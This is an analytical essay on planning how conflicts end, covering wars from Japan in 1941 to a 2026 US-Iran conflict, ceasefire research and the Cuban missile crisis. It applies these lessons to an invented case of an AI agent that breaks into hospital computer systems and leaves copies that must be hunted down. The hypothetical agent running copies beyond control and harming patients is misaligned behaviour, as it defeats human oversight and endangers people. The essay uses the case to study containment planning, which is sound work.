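Tierney's remedy is to plan backwards from a detailed picture of the end, repeatedly asking what must come just before. In the invented hospital case, the incident cannot end while any copy of the agent is active. Engineers need the agent's logs to confirm that no copy is. The logs will be available only if the company has not wiped its machines, so the order to preserve the machines must reach it within the first few hours. A planner who started from the intrusion would probably think first of shutting the agent down,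 and might never consider the logs.

People who plan early may be calmer, but they know less than those who later manage the crisis. At hour 12, ministers in the hospital case know which systems are down and how many patients have died, which nobody could have known a year before. Wunische (2019), in *The Lost Art of Exiting a War*, replies that leaders can revise a plan as conditions change. He values planning because it forces them to rank their interests and anticipate the opponent's response, even if they never carry out the plan as written.

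Some choices also become harder to make as a crisis goes on. Micciche argues that the public's angry demand for harsh reparations from Germany after the First World War helped prevent a lasting peace. A minister who first proposes a 48-hour hold after two patients have died may look weak, but if her government accepted the hold a year ago, she only has to keep a promise. It seems best to settle procedures early and let the people who have the evidence judge what happened.

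### Leaving as the goal

"Exit strategy" began as a business term. According to the Heritage Foundation's *'Exit strategy' — a mere phrase, not a strategy*, nobody used it in a military context until April 1993, when Secretary of State Warren Christopher made an exit strategy one of his conditions for using force. That October, President Clinton gave US troops six months to leave Somalia. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Exit Strategy’ for Somalia Plows New Military Ground* (1993), strategists praised him for recognising how little was at stake for the United States, but warned that his opponents could wait out the deadline.

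Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, then argued in a speech published by PBS that "sharp withdrawal deadlines" should be the norm for keeping peace after internal conflicts, though not for deterring aggression or defending vital interests. *Peacekeeping Exit Strategy* claims that deadlines also improve accountability, reduce inertia and make countries more willing to take part. The last benefit could carry over to AI, since a company that would fight an open-ended halt might accept a 30-day one.

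Gideon Rose attacked this thinking in a 1998 essay, *The Exit Strategy Delusion*. According to a New York Times essay reprinted by the Indian newspaper DT Next in 2026, his central objection was that demanding an exit strategy makes departure an objective of the operation, when it should be a consequence of success. He thought leaders should first ask why they are going in. Rose also warned that timelines turn American troops into "lame ducks". A Small Wars Journal article quotes that phrase and argues that timelines leave commanders unable to adapt. According to the Hoover Institution, Rose preferred contingency plans for unexpected developments.

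Wunische thinks the disagreement is partly about words. Critics use "exit strategy" to mean moving people and equipment out of a country, which he would call exit tactics. In his view, a strategy includes the political aims, so it has to exist before the war. He also argues that leaders who wait for the right moment to plan a withdrawal never find it, because troops who stay keep acquiring new missions.

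Rose objects to planning a departure and treating it as an ending, not to planning for endings. He dedicated a later book, *How Wars End*, "To the victims of bad planning", as HistoryNet reports, and Tierney cites him in support of planning backwards from the desired result.

A company can easily make the same mistake with AI by switching a system off and calling the incident closed. In the hospital case, the wiped machines would have met a termination condition of "the agent is off", but not one that required working hospitals and a search for other copies.

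The Wilson Quarterly's *Exit Lessons* argues that it hardly matters whether an intervening power leaves slowly, keeps a residual force behind or waits for credible institutions, because the result depends much more on conditions when the intervention ends. If so, exit plans for wars may achieve little. A plan for an AI incident has more influence over those conditions, because the company's first steps can determine whether any evidence survives.

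### The Afghan deadline of 2009

On 1 December 2009 President Obama announced that he would send 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan and that withdrawals would begin in July 2011. Miller reports that Obama knew a timetable might lead the Taliban to think they need only "run out the clock". He set one anyway because he thought the war would lose public support without an end in sight. Robert Gates, his defence secretary, hoped a deadline would make the Afghan government take responsibility for its own security.

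Violence rose 94 percent from 2009 to 2010, when attacks should have fallen if the Taliban had simply waited. The rise was perhaps partly because more American troops meant more fighting. Attacks began to decline in May 2011 and kept falling through 2012, which Miller credits to the extra troops. The number of US troops then fell from 65,000 at the start of 2013 to 9,800 in 2015. According to unpublished assessments, violence was 15 to 20 percent higher in 2013 than in 2012, and civilian deaths reached a record in 2014. After the Taliban seized the city of Kunduz in 2015, Obama abandoned his plan to bring all the troops home before he left office.

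The benefits mostly failed to appear. World Bank indicators showed hardly any improvement in Afghan governance. The share of Americans who called the war a mistake rose from 36 percent in November 2009 to 49 percent in February 2014, although two thirds supported the timetable in July 2010. Miller judges Vietnam and Iraq similarly, and concludes that withdrawal deadlines almost certainly made the outcomes worse. He concedes that many other failures contributed and that the United States might have failed anyway. Three lost or unfinished wars cannot show what would have happened without deadlines, particularly since leaders may set deadlines when they already expect to lose.

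Fetzer, Souza and colleagues (2021) provide a better test in *Security Transitions*, though they studied the handover from NATO to Afghan forces between 2011 and 2014, not Obama's speech. NATO handed over districts in five groups at different times, so the researchers could compare districts under Afghan control with those still waiting, using military records of attacks and surveys of about 370,000 Afghans. Violence fell after officials announced a local handover and surged after the foreign troops physically left. NATO may have chosen which bases to close first based on how dangerous they were, so for the second result the researchers relied on differences in districts' distance from the ten airfields through which the troops and their equipment left.

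One explanation for the pattern is that the Taliban were "lying low". NATO could not see how strong they were and judged by the level of violence, so strong insurgents had a reason to look weak until the troops had gone.

This supports the objection that opponents wait, but it also weakens the usual remedy. Miller, in line with military doctrine, would tie withdrawal to conditions instead of dates. But if the condition were a quiet district, the Taliban could easily meet it for a few months. Two states ending a campaign of sabotage would have the same problem if their termination condition were a month without intrusions, because hidden software can stay inactive for a month. A better condition would require each side to hand over a list of its ways into the other's networks, which the other side could then close. The list might be incomplete, but each side would still lose some access with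 every entry it gave up.

Keeping an exit plan secret may not stop an opponent from waiting it out. President Nixon never published his timetable for leaving Vietnam, but North Vietnam could see the troops leaving. An accident involves no opponent, so this objection matters for an AI exit plan mainly when somebody has disguised an attack as an accident or could use the pause to prepare an attack.

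### Whether a safe exit invites more risk

A reliable way out could make people more willing to take risks, which economists call moral hazard. A company may test its agents less carefully if it expects a foreign government to hold off for 48 hours and help read the logs. A minister may approve a bolder cyber operation if she thinks a phone call can calm things down afterwards. Suppose an exit plan reduces the harm of an average incident from 100 to 60. The plan then reduces total harm only if it increases the number of incidents by less than two thirds.

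Wunische thinks that exit planning can give leaders a reason to stay out of a war, because if they cannot find an acceptable exit beforehand, they are unlikely to find one in the middle of it. Tierney similarly suggests that the Bush administration might have avoided the Iraq war if it had thought about the ending from the start.

Their reply works best for deliberate decisions such as invading a country. Nobody decides to have an AI accident, although a regulator could ask a company, before it releases an agent, how it would find and stop every copy. For accidents, it matters more who bears the burden of the exit. In the hospital case, the company has to open its machines and pass an outside test after an incident, so the procedure gives it no reason to become careless. The objection would apply more strongly to a plan that shielded the company from claims or publicity in return for its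 help.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

Exit plans, like contracts, cannot list every case. An agreement about AI agents that break into hospital computer systems may not cover an agent that floods a currency market with orders. Worse, its wording may apply to a case in which the agreed step does harm. Economists call such contracts incomplete, and they closely study who has the right to decide when the contract doesn't specify what to do. An exit plan can name who decides in cases its writers did not foresee. Officials who already talk regularly will also find it easier to settle what the plan left out.

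Mengesha and colleagues use Britain's pandemic planning to show how a detailed forecast can fail. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease, as they did with COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues judge that this gap made the response ineffective. An AI plan could fail in the same way if it assumed that the developer would notice an incident first, but a foreign hospital did instead.

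In capability-based planning, a government prepares people, legal powers and tools that would be useful in many scenarios, instead of writing a script for one. Proponents of this approach assembled 28 scenarios of AI emergencies, covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. They chose the scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, because a narrow set biases the result. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios in an older American list of national emergencies were about terrorism.

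A capability here means something a government can do to a particular target, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each capability in each scenario, a rater asks whether it would help, whether a competent government could use it without preparation, and whether anything could replace it. The rater also scores its effectiveness and side effects.

In the August 2026 pilot, which covered 13 of the 65 capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every method of setting priorities. The exception was a method that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a model in use. Coordination therefore looked useful in most cases, though rarely decisive. All but one of the 13 capabilities generally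 needed advance preparation. The ranking may well change, because the research team supplied the ratings itself, and having several raters cover every capability and scenario would take thousands of judgements.

Capability-based planning handles surprises better than an exit plan, but Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not specify triggers. Capability-based planning also gives a foreign government nothing to rely on, because State B cannot tell from the quality of State A's emergency team whether anyone in A will call. The two approaches fit together fairly well, since an exit plan can require a call within an hour and a capable team gives the caller something useful to say.

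### When a binding rule pays

The dispute over foresight is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a binding rule gains *g*, compared with deciding afresh, when the case its authors foresaw arrives, and loses *l* when some other case arrives. If the foreseen case has probability *p*, the rule is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* on average. It pays when

*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

An example with invented values shows when the rule that B does not retaliate for 48 hours is worthwhile. If the incident was an accident, the wait prevents a needless strike and gains 30. If it was an attack, the wait gives the attacker two free days and loses 60. The rule has a positive expected value only if more than 60/90, or two thirds, of the events that trigger it are accidents. If 80 percent are, its expected value is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 60 = 12.

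The share of real accidents may not stay at 80 percent. Once officers in A know that B will wait, they have a reason to make attacks look like accidents. If the share falls to 60 percent, the rule is worth −6.

An escape clause lets B suspend the rule when the facts don't fit. This reduces the loss if the incident was an attack, but it also lets angry leaders call an accident an attack and strike. Suppose B can suspend the rule alone and does so in 80 percent of attacks and 50 percent of accidents. The loss falls from 60 to 12, and the gain falls from 30 to 15. If B must first persuade a neutral country, it might suspend the rule in only 10 percent of accidents, but the delay would also lower the share for attacks to 40 percent. The loss is then 36 and the gain 27.

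| Escape clause | Value if half are accidents | Value if 90 percent are accidents | Break-even share of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −15 | 21 | 67% |
| B decides alone | 1.5 | 12.3 | 44% |
| A neutral country must agree | −4.5 | 20.7 | 57% |

With these figures, a loose clause makes the rule worth having when attacks and accidents are equally common, but removes much of the rule's value when nearly every incident is an accident. Relying on the neutral country removes almost none of that value in the second case, and gives some protection if the people who wrote the rule have misjudged the odds.

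The calculation also changes if engineers can read the agent's logs faster. If they need only 12 hours, B can agree to a shorter wait. If the shorter wait reduces the loss from 60 to 15 and leaves the gain at 30, the gains and losses from a rule with no escape clause balance when a third of the events are accidents.

Negotiators sometimes rely on an exception that they haven't written into the agreement. Miller reports that American and Iraqi officials widely expected to agree on keeping some US troops in Iraq after the 2011 withdrawal deadline. They never did, and within three years the United States was fighting there again.

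### Four disagreements

Both sides accept that governments often handle endings badly. They disagree on four points that argument alone cannot settle.

One disagreement is over whether people use plans at all. Those who favour planning expect a written procedure to guide officials when they are tired and frightened. Sceptics can point to the Desert Crossing war game, which nobody could remember, and to the policy that Bremer dropped. Better plans would make little difference if officials ignored them under pressure.

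A binding rule, which officials can't easily set aside, stays in force when moods change, but it also applies when it is wrong. Whether it helps depends largely on how often its trigger identifies the right case, and on whether opponents learn to set it off or exploit it.

The third is whether leaders can specify an acceptable ending before they start. Iklé's followers think they can. Rose feared that leaders would specify their own departure instead, and the Taliban seem to have shown that an opponent can meet a condition only for as long as doing so is useful. The end of an AI accident may be easier to specify than the end of a war, since engineers can check whether hospitals are working, but it is harder to say when the other government should stop being suspicious.

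The last question is whether a plan will be followed when many parties are involved. In Afghanistan, a joint board of NATO and Afghan officials assessed which districts were ready for Afghan control, using agreed criteria such as security and the strength of local forces. Fetzer and colleagues report that the Afghan cabinet made the final choice, and that President Karzai reportedly wanted the first group of districts to be ethnically and regionally balanced. That group included districts the board had not recommended.

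## Wars that ended with and without a plan

Wars provide the longest record of governments planning an ending, or failing to. A fair comparison has to cover what officials wrote before each war, what they assumed, what happened, and whether the plan made the difference. The last is by far the hardest to establish. Few wars are wholly planned or unplanned, and there were several plans even for Iraq in 2003, the usual example of a war without one.

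### Japan and Germany

Japan's leaders had a paper in 1941 on how their war would end, although Tierney counts Japan among the governments that neglected the question. On 15 November, three weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor, ministers and military chiefs adopted a proposal for hastening the end of the war against the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek. Under the proposal, Japan would seize South-East Asia and its oil, which would let it hold out for a long time. Germany and Italy would help force Britain to surrender, and the Americans, left alone, would lose the will to continue. The paper also listed good moments to seek peace: the end of the main operations in the south, the surrender of Chiang, and a favourable turn in Europe, such as the conquest of Britain.

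The plan depended on the last of these, which Japan could not control. The Soviet army began its counter-offensive outside Moscow on 5 December, two days before Pearl Harbor. The first moment came in the spring of 1942, but Japan's leaders were winning and chose to push further into the Pacific instead of making an offer. In the summer of 1945 they asked the Soviet Union to mediate, while Stalin was preparing to attack them.

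Japan's plan therefore did little to help end the war, and it may have done harm before the war by letting doubtful ministers believe there was a way out. Wunische hopes that leaders who cannot find an acceptable exit will stay out of a war, but Japan's leaders wrote an exit plan that relied on another country's victory and went to war anyway. An AI exit plan would have the same fault if it relied on a cloud company in a third country to shut down copies of an agent and nobody had asked the company.

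The Allies spent three years preparing to occupy Germany. The US Army opened a school for military governors in Virginia in May 1942, when German armies were still deep inside the Soviet Union. In 1943 Allied staff in London wrote plans called Rankin for three possible events: a sharp weakening of German forces, a German withdrawal from occupied countries, and a sudden surrender. In 1944 American, British and Soviet diplomats agreed on which zone each country would occupy.

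The agreement on zones held even though American troops were far inside the future Soviet zone when Germany surrendered. Churchill wanted to keep them there as a bargaining chip, but in July 1945 they withdrew to the agreed line. Without that line, the two armies would have had to negotiate one on the spot, while each held ground the other wanted.

The economic policy went much worse. JCS 1067, the directive that President Truman approved in May 1945, told the American commander to "take no steps looking toward the economic rehabilitation of Germany". It assumed that the main danger was a German recovery. Within two years the Americans were more worried about hunger, the cost of feeding their zone, and Soviet influence in a ruined Europe. General Lucius Clay, who governed the zone, used an exception for measures to prevent disease and unrest. In July 1947 a new directive replaced JCS 1067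 and called for a stable and productive Germany.

The Allies got much of the procedure right and an important part of the policy wrong, and it helped that they could replace the policy. It is harder to tell how much the planning contributed to West Germany's later success, because Germany's total defeat had removed the commitment problem and fear of the Soviet Union gave West Germans and Americans a strong reason to cooperate. Japan also became a peaceful ally, even though its own plan for ending the war had failed completely.

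### Korea

Nobody wrote a plan for ending the Korean War before it began in June 1950. Negotiators first met on 10 July 1951 and by 26 July had agreed on a five-item agenda: adopting the agenda, a line between the armies with a demilitarised zone, arrangements for supervising the ceasefire, prisoners of war, and recommendations to governments. They provisionally agreed on the line by late November, but the armistice came only in July 1953. Tuck, in *Theoretical Perspectives on the Ending of Wars*, notes that the war lasted three years although neither side had any chance of a clear-cut victory after the first year.

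Disagreement over returning prisoners caused most of the delay in the Korean War armistice talks. The Geneva Convention of 1949 required states to send prisoners home promptly once fighting ended. That rule was written out of concern about governments that kept prisoners, with less thought given to prisoners who didn't want to go home. The United States insisted on letting prisoners choose. In April 1952 UN negotiators led the other side to expect that about 116,000 would return, but when the UN command questioned the prisoners, it found that about 70,000 would. Chinese and North Korean leaders could not easily accept such a public rejection by their own soldiers.

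The agenda kept this problem from holding up everything else but did not solve it. Negotiators had already drafted most of the armistice when the deadlock eased in spring 1953, after Stalin's death and a change of president in Washington. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, then tried to wreck the deal by releasing about 27,000 prisoners who did not want to return to the North. He was a spoiler in the strict sense because he wanted the war to go on until Korea was united. South Korea never signed the armistice, but American promises of aid and a defence treaty persuaded Rhee not to obstruct it.

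The Korean armistice recommended holding a political conference within three months. The conference took place in Geneva in 1954 and failed, and there is still no peace treaty. Yet the line has held for more than seventy years, with a demilitarised zone four kilometres wide and a joint commission to deal with violations. A holding action can evidently last for decades without a condition for ending it, as long as both sides can see who has crossed the line. Two governments with agents in each other's networks would have no such line to monitor.

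### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

President Bush stopped the ground war against Iraq on 28 February 1991, after about 100 hours, because he had achieved his stated aim of driving Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. Three days later General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, met Iraqi generals at Safwan. He had instructions on military matters, such as returning prisoners and keeping the armies apart, but hardly any on what should happen inside Iraq. The Iraqis asked permission to fly helicopters because the bombing had destroyed so many bridges. Schwarzkopf agreed, and he also allowed armed helicopters when they asked. The Iraqi army used them against the uprisings that had begun in the south and soon spread to the Kurdish north.

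A ban on helicopters would have been easy to write beforehand. It might not have saved the rebels, because the army also had tanks and artillery, and Bush did not want American troops in an Iraqi civil war. Still, Schwarzkopf conceded something important because it looked like a technical detail. An official dealing with an AI incident could do the same by letting a company keep one copy of an agent running for diagnosis.

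The plan for ending the 1991 war with Iraq led to a quick halt in the fighting and then twelve years of confrontation. The UN Security Council set formal ceasefire terms that April, including weapons inspections. American and British aircraft then patrolled parts of Iraq until the next war began in 2003.

In 2003 the United States had other written plans for Iraq besides the war game and the policy for an interim authority described earlier. Retired general Jay Garner set up an office for post-war Iraq in January. His staff prepared for burning oil wells, refugees and hunger, most of which did not happen on the scale they feared. They also assumed that Iraqi ministries and police would keep working. After Baghdad fell in April, looters stripped most of the ministries, and many of the police went home.

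In March Bush had approved a proposal to keep much of the regular Iraqi army and use it for reconstruction. On 23 May Bremer dissolved the army, which left several hundred thousand trained soldiers without jobs. Defenders of the decision say the army had already deserted, so there was nothing to keep. The plan failed either because it wrongly assumed the army would still be there, as they suggest, or because a new official could discard it. Since a plan did exist, Iraq is weak evidence that the absence of one caused the disaster.

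### Iran: the war without a written ending

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began striking Iran. They said they aimed to bring about regime change and target Iran's nuclear and ballistic missile programmes, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, with help from American intelligence. Iran fired at Israel, American bases and neighbouring Gulf states, and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Within days Israel was also fighting Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed militia in Lebanon.

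No American or Israeli exit plan written before the war seems to be public. A secret one may exist, but Trump's statements do not suggest he was following it. On 6 March he wrote that there would be no deal short of unconditional surrender. On 9 March he called the war "very complete, pretty much". By 25 March Pakistani officials had delivered a 15-point American proposal to Tehran, and Iran answered with five points of its own, including reparations and recognition of its sovereignty over the strait.

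Regime change also made a poor termination condition, because it can mean almost anything. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, which most people would call continuity. In November, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, Trump said he had not cared much about regime change, and that dealing with three successive leaderships was a radical change anyway. Tuck observes that states often fight for aims that are undeclared or diffuse, or that change during the war, which makes it hard to judge whether the war is working.

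Pakistan brokered a two-week ceasefire on 7 and 8 April, hours before a deadline set by Trump. He had threatened to destroy Iran's bridges and power plants once it passed. The two sides released no agreed text (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Iran Ceasefire and Negotiations*, 2026) and described the terms differently. Pakistan's prime minister said the ceasefire covered Lebanon. Netanyahu said it did not, Trump agreed with him, and the same day Israel launched its heaviest strikes of the war so far on Lebanon. Iran then halted traffic through the strait again. Israel and Lebanon agreed on a separate ten-day truce on 16 April.

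Vice President JD Vance met Iranian officials in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April, in the highest-level talks between the two countries since 1979. The talks failed, and Trump said the nuclear programme was the reason. The United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports the next day, and on 21 April Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely. In early May the US Navy began helping commercial ships through the strait, Iran attacked targets in the United Arab Emirates, and American and Iranian forces exchanged fire. Trump said the ceasefire was on "life support".

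By late May, Trump was describing a deal between the U.S. and Iran as "largely negotiated". Davenport and Rostampour (2026) report in *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal* that both governments had already accepted that it would leave the nuclear details for later.

### The June memorandum

Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-paragraph memorandum on 17 June. A senior American official read it to reporters, and Semafor's *Read the Iran deal, as told by the US* gives the transcript. The memorandum declared a permanent end to military operations "on all fronts, including in Lebanon". The United States would allow Iranian oil sales at once and lift its blockade within 30 days. Iran would use its "best efforts" to give commercial ships safe passage, free of charge for 60 days. It would also keep its nuclear programme as it was, while the United States imposed no new sanctions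 and sent no more forces to the region. The two governments would negotiate a final deal within 60 days, which they could extend by mutual consent, and the UN Security Council would endorse the deal.

This was much better than the April ceasefire and contained several parts of an exit plan. The freeze on the nuclear programme, sanctions and troops was a holding action. The order of negotiation was also clear. Under paragraph 13, talks on the remaining issues would start only once both sides had begun to carry out the paragraphs on hostilities, the blockade, shipping, oil sales and frozen funds.

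The memorandum did not, however, specify how to establish who had attacked a ship, or what the other side could do in response. It promised only that an "executive mechanism" for monitoring would follow. The words "best efforts" also left the shipping clause open to dispute. Iran insisted that ships take a route it had authorised, while the United States expected them to pass freely.

Paragraph 13 also made the nuclear talks depend on paragraph 1, which covered the United States and Iran "and their allies in the current war". This was a weakness because the talks then depended on Lebanon, where Israel was fighting and had not signed the agreement. Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) reported that Netanyahu said Israel was not bound and that its troops would stay in southern Lebanon as long as necessary. Trump, who had excluded Lebanon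 in April, now wrote that he expected a complete ceasefire on all fronts. Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026) reported that Hezbollah thanked Iran for insisting on Lebanon's inclusion.

The text's terms covered Israel, and Iran and Pakistan treated Israel as bound by them, but Israel denied that it was. According to Chatham House's *Will the US–Iran ceasefire hold?* (2026), the first negotiations, in Switzerland, began two days late because Tehran insisted that the deal included a ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah. The delegations met on 21 and 22 June and agreed to set up working groups on monitoring and dispute resolution, which were needed about a week later.

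In late June the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. The two sides then agreed to halt attacks and meet again, an American official told RFE/RL (*US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*), and they held a second round of talks in Qatar. The halt lasted about a week. After attacks on at least three more ships, American forces struck Iran on 7 July, and Iran hit American facilities in Kuwait and Bahrain. Washington revoked the permission for oil sales. On 8 July Trump said that the ceasefire was "over" but that his negotiators could keep talking, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US says Iran ceasefire ‘over’ after fighting flares*. That night American forces hit 90 targets, and Iran retaliated with strikes on Jordan. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) contrasts this wider fighting with the more contained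 exchanges before it.

Business Standard's *US-Iran conflict* reports that Washington called the attacks on tankers a violation of the memorandum's promise of safe passage, and that Tehran replied that the American strikes violated paragraph 1. By mid-July the United States had reinstated its blockade and Iran had declared the strait closed. Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran MoU still alive?* quotes an Iranian spokesman who said the memorandum had entered a "crisis phase" and promised "commitment for commitment". Neither government formally declared the memorandum void.

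### Since the memorandum

A senior Iranian official said the two sides were not discussing an extension, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ceasefire extension is not in the cards for US-Iran talks, official says*, and the memorandum expired in August. The House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) found no talks on ending the conflict six months after the first strikes. On 20 September an Iranian official announced seven conditions for Washington to meet before any negotiation. La Nouvelle Tribune's *L'Iran dit n'avoir « plus rien à discuter » avec les États-Unis* (2026) notes that Iran has never published the full list, although officials have mentioned an end to the war on all fronts, the release of frozen funds and the lifting of the blockade. Keeping termination conditions secret makes them harder to meet, even for an opponent who might want to.

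Indirect talks resumed through mediators, and Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, reported on 9 November that Trump had given his clearest sign yet that diplomacy might avert another major escalation. The two sides disagreed over who should move first. Sources told Reuters, in a report published by Khaleej Times as *Insight — Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026), that Tehran wanted the blockade lifted, its assets released and its oil sales restored before substantive talks. Washington wanted simultaneous steps, with verifiable nuclear commitments from the outset. The June memorandum had set out an order close to the one Tehran wanted, and its collapse made that order harder for Washington to accept again. The collapse also hurt Iran's negotiators. Alan Eyre, a former American diplomat, said that Iranian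 hardliners had watched the speaker of parliament suffer politically for his link to the earlier agreement.

On 20 November CBS News reported that the United States and Israel were considering a new offensive, according to JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that on 1 December a Qatari official still hoped to revive the negotiations, two days after Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that two more tankers had struck mines. After an earlier incident in November, a British maritime agency said that projectiles of unknown origin had hit two tankers, while Iran's navy said that a tanker had hit a mine.

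Accounts of the outcome differ as much as accounts of the ceasefire. Trump says he would fight the war again because Iran cannot be allowed a nuclear weapon, and a US official told Reuters that economic pressure was "devastating" Iran. A senior European official said the campaign had "achieved the opposite of what was intended" by strengthening the hardliners and making the nuclear problem worse. Western intelligence reports suggest that much of Iran's highly enriched uranium is probably buried deep in a fortified site. Another European official said many Revolutionary Guards officers believe they have won. In June, *No victory, no defeat* (Hussain, 2026) called the result a freeze because the attackers had killed Iran's leaders and damaged its forces but had not made it give up its missiles, nuclear knowledge or allies. *A misguided war, a flawed deal, and a dangerous future* (2026), an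 Atlantic Council essay by a supporter of the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, condemns both the war and the ceasefire terms.

The lack of an exit plan can explain only part of this. A plan could probably have helped with Hormuz, since planners had expected for decades that Iran might close the strait in a war, and a written procedure for investigating attacks on ships might have made the June memorandum last longer. But Washington and Tehran also disagreed about uranium enrichment, on which several rounds of talks had stalled before the war. By November both seemed to expect their positions to improve with time, and no procedure could have removed that expectation. Tuck explains that such an expectation prolongs wars because it gives a government little reason to settle now.

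### Whether stronger written terms last longer

Statistical studies can cover more wars than case studies, but in less detail. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), the political scientist Page Fortna studied 48 ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to the late 1990s. She counted the protective measures in each agreement and estimated how they affected the risk, at any given time, that the same states would go back to war. Peace lasted longer after stronger agreements. Demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees by outside countries, peacekeepers and joint commissions for resolving disputes seemed to help most.

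Peace might last after strong agreements only because governments sign them when they already want peace. Fortna therefore took account of conditions that make peace easier or harder, such as whether one side had won decisively, how deadly the war was, and whether the two countries had a long history of conflict. She also argued that states may put more effort into agreements when they expect trouble, in which case a simple comparison would make strong agreements look less useful than they are.

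Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen used Fortna's data in their reply, *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005). They argue that if outsiders force a ceasefire before the two sides' expectations have converged, at least one side may still think it could get more by fighting, and it will try again when the pressure eases. They found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to break down if they were reached under outside pressure or followed wars in which the advantage had swung back and forth, and that strong terms did not reliably prevent this.

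The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A demilitarised zone can prevent a war that neither side wants, but can do little to stop a side that has decided to fight. AI incidents more often resemble the unwanted war, at least when they really are accidents. But if an ally pressed state B to call off its retaliation before B's engineers had read the agent's logs, the calm might last only until the ally stopped pressing.

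Neither study can settle the matter with 48 ceasefires. Several belong to the same conflicts, such as those between Israel and its neighbours, so they are not independent tests. If the ceasefires were split evenly into four groups, by whether their terms were strong or weak and whether outsiders had imposed them, each group would contain only 12, and two or three wars could change the result.

The cases above do not help much to choose between the theories either. Fortna would expect Korea's armistice to last because it had a demilitarised zone and a joint commission. Werner and Yuen would expect the same because it followed two years of stalemate in which both sides learned that they could not win. Both theories would predict trouble for the Iranian memorandum, which had no peacekeepers, guarantor or working commission and left the two sides with very different ideas of who was winning.

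### Why none of this isolates planning

Fortna, Werner and Yuen studied terms that negotiators wrote to end a war, not plans written before the war. Even if strong ceasefire terms prolong peace, that doesn't show that officials could have drafted them years earlier, or that anyone would have looked at the draft.

The cases do include plans from before the ending, but the outcome of each has other plausible causes.

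| Case | Plan before the fighting | What else could explain the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941–45 | A paper on hastening the end | American industrial strength; Germany's defeat |
| Germany, 1945 | None known for the ending; occupation plans from 1942, during the war | Total defeat; the Soviet threat; American aid |
| Korea, 1953 | None known; an agenda in 1951 | Stalin's death; stalemate; American troops who stayed |
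| Iraq, 1991 | Few political instructions | Bush's wish to avoid an Iraqi civil war |
| Iraq, 2003 | Several plans, mostly unused | Too few troops; old sectarian divisions |
| Iran, 2026 | None published | The nuclear dispute; Israel's separate aims |

The larger problem is that governments do not choose at random which wars to write plans for. Suppose 50 wars are easy to end and 50 are hard. With or without a plan, easy wars end well 70 percent of the time and hard ones 20 percent. If governments write plans for 40 of the easy wars and 10 of the hard ones, 30 of the 50 wars with plans end well, compared with 15 of the 50 without, so planning appears to double the chance of success even though it has no effect.

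The error can also make a useful plan look harmful. Suppose a plan raises the chance of a good ending by ten percentage points, but governments plan mainly for the wars that worry them, 40 of the hard ones and 10 of the easy ones. Then 20 of the 50 wars with a plan end well, compared with 30 of the 50 without one. Nobody knows which of these patterns is closer to the truth, and it may differ between countries.

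Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as a good ending. Korea's talks took two years and produced a ceasefire that has lasted for decades, while the talks at Safwan ended the day they began and led to years of patrols and air strikes. Researchers would rank Safwan above Korea if they measured how quickly fighting stopped, but below it if they measured how long peace lasted.

Finally, any collection of wars leaves out wars that were avoided. If Wunische is right that looking for an exit sometimes persuades leaders to stay out, the best results of exit planning are missing from the data. The data also leave out confrontations that officials settled with an agreed procedure before fighting began.

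## International crises and the procedures agreed before them

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and they had no agreed way to communicate quickly.

On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President Kennedy a letter suggesting that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The American embassy in Moscow had to translate, encode and cable it in parts, and the last part reached Washington nearly twelve hours after the embassy received it. The next morning, before Kennedy had replied, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter that also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that his coded reports left Washington by Western Union, which sent a messenger on a bicycle to collect them.

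That evening the president's brother Robert met Dobrynin and told him that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within months, provided Moscow never said so publicly. The next day Khrushchev announced, again by radio, that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

The Cuban missile crisis is some evidence that leaders can find a way out without a plan. No American official could have written the trade that ended it into a plan beforehand, because the trade depended on the NATO allies not knowing about it. But on 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without orders from Moscow, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska. Neither government had a procedure for telling the other that such an event was a mistake, and most of the agreements they wrote over the next 27 years were meant to provide one.

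### The hotline and the nuclear accidents agreement

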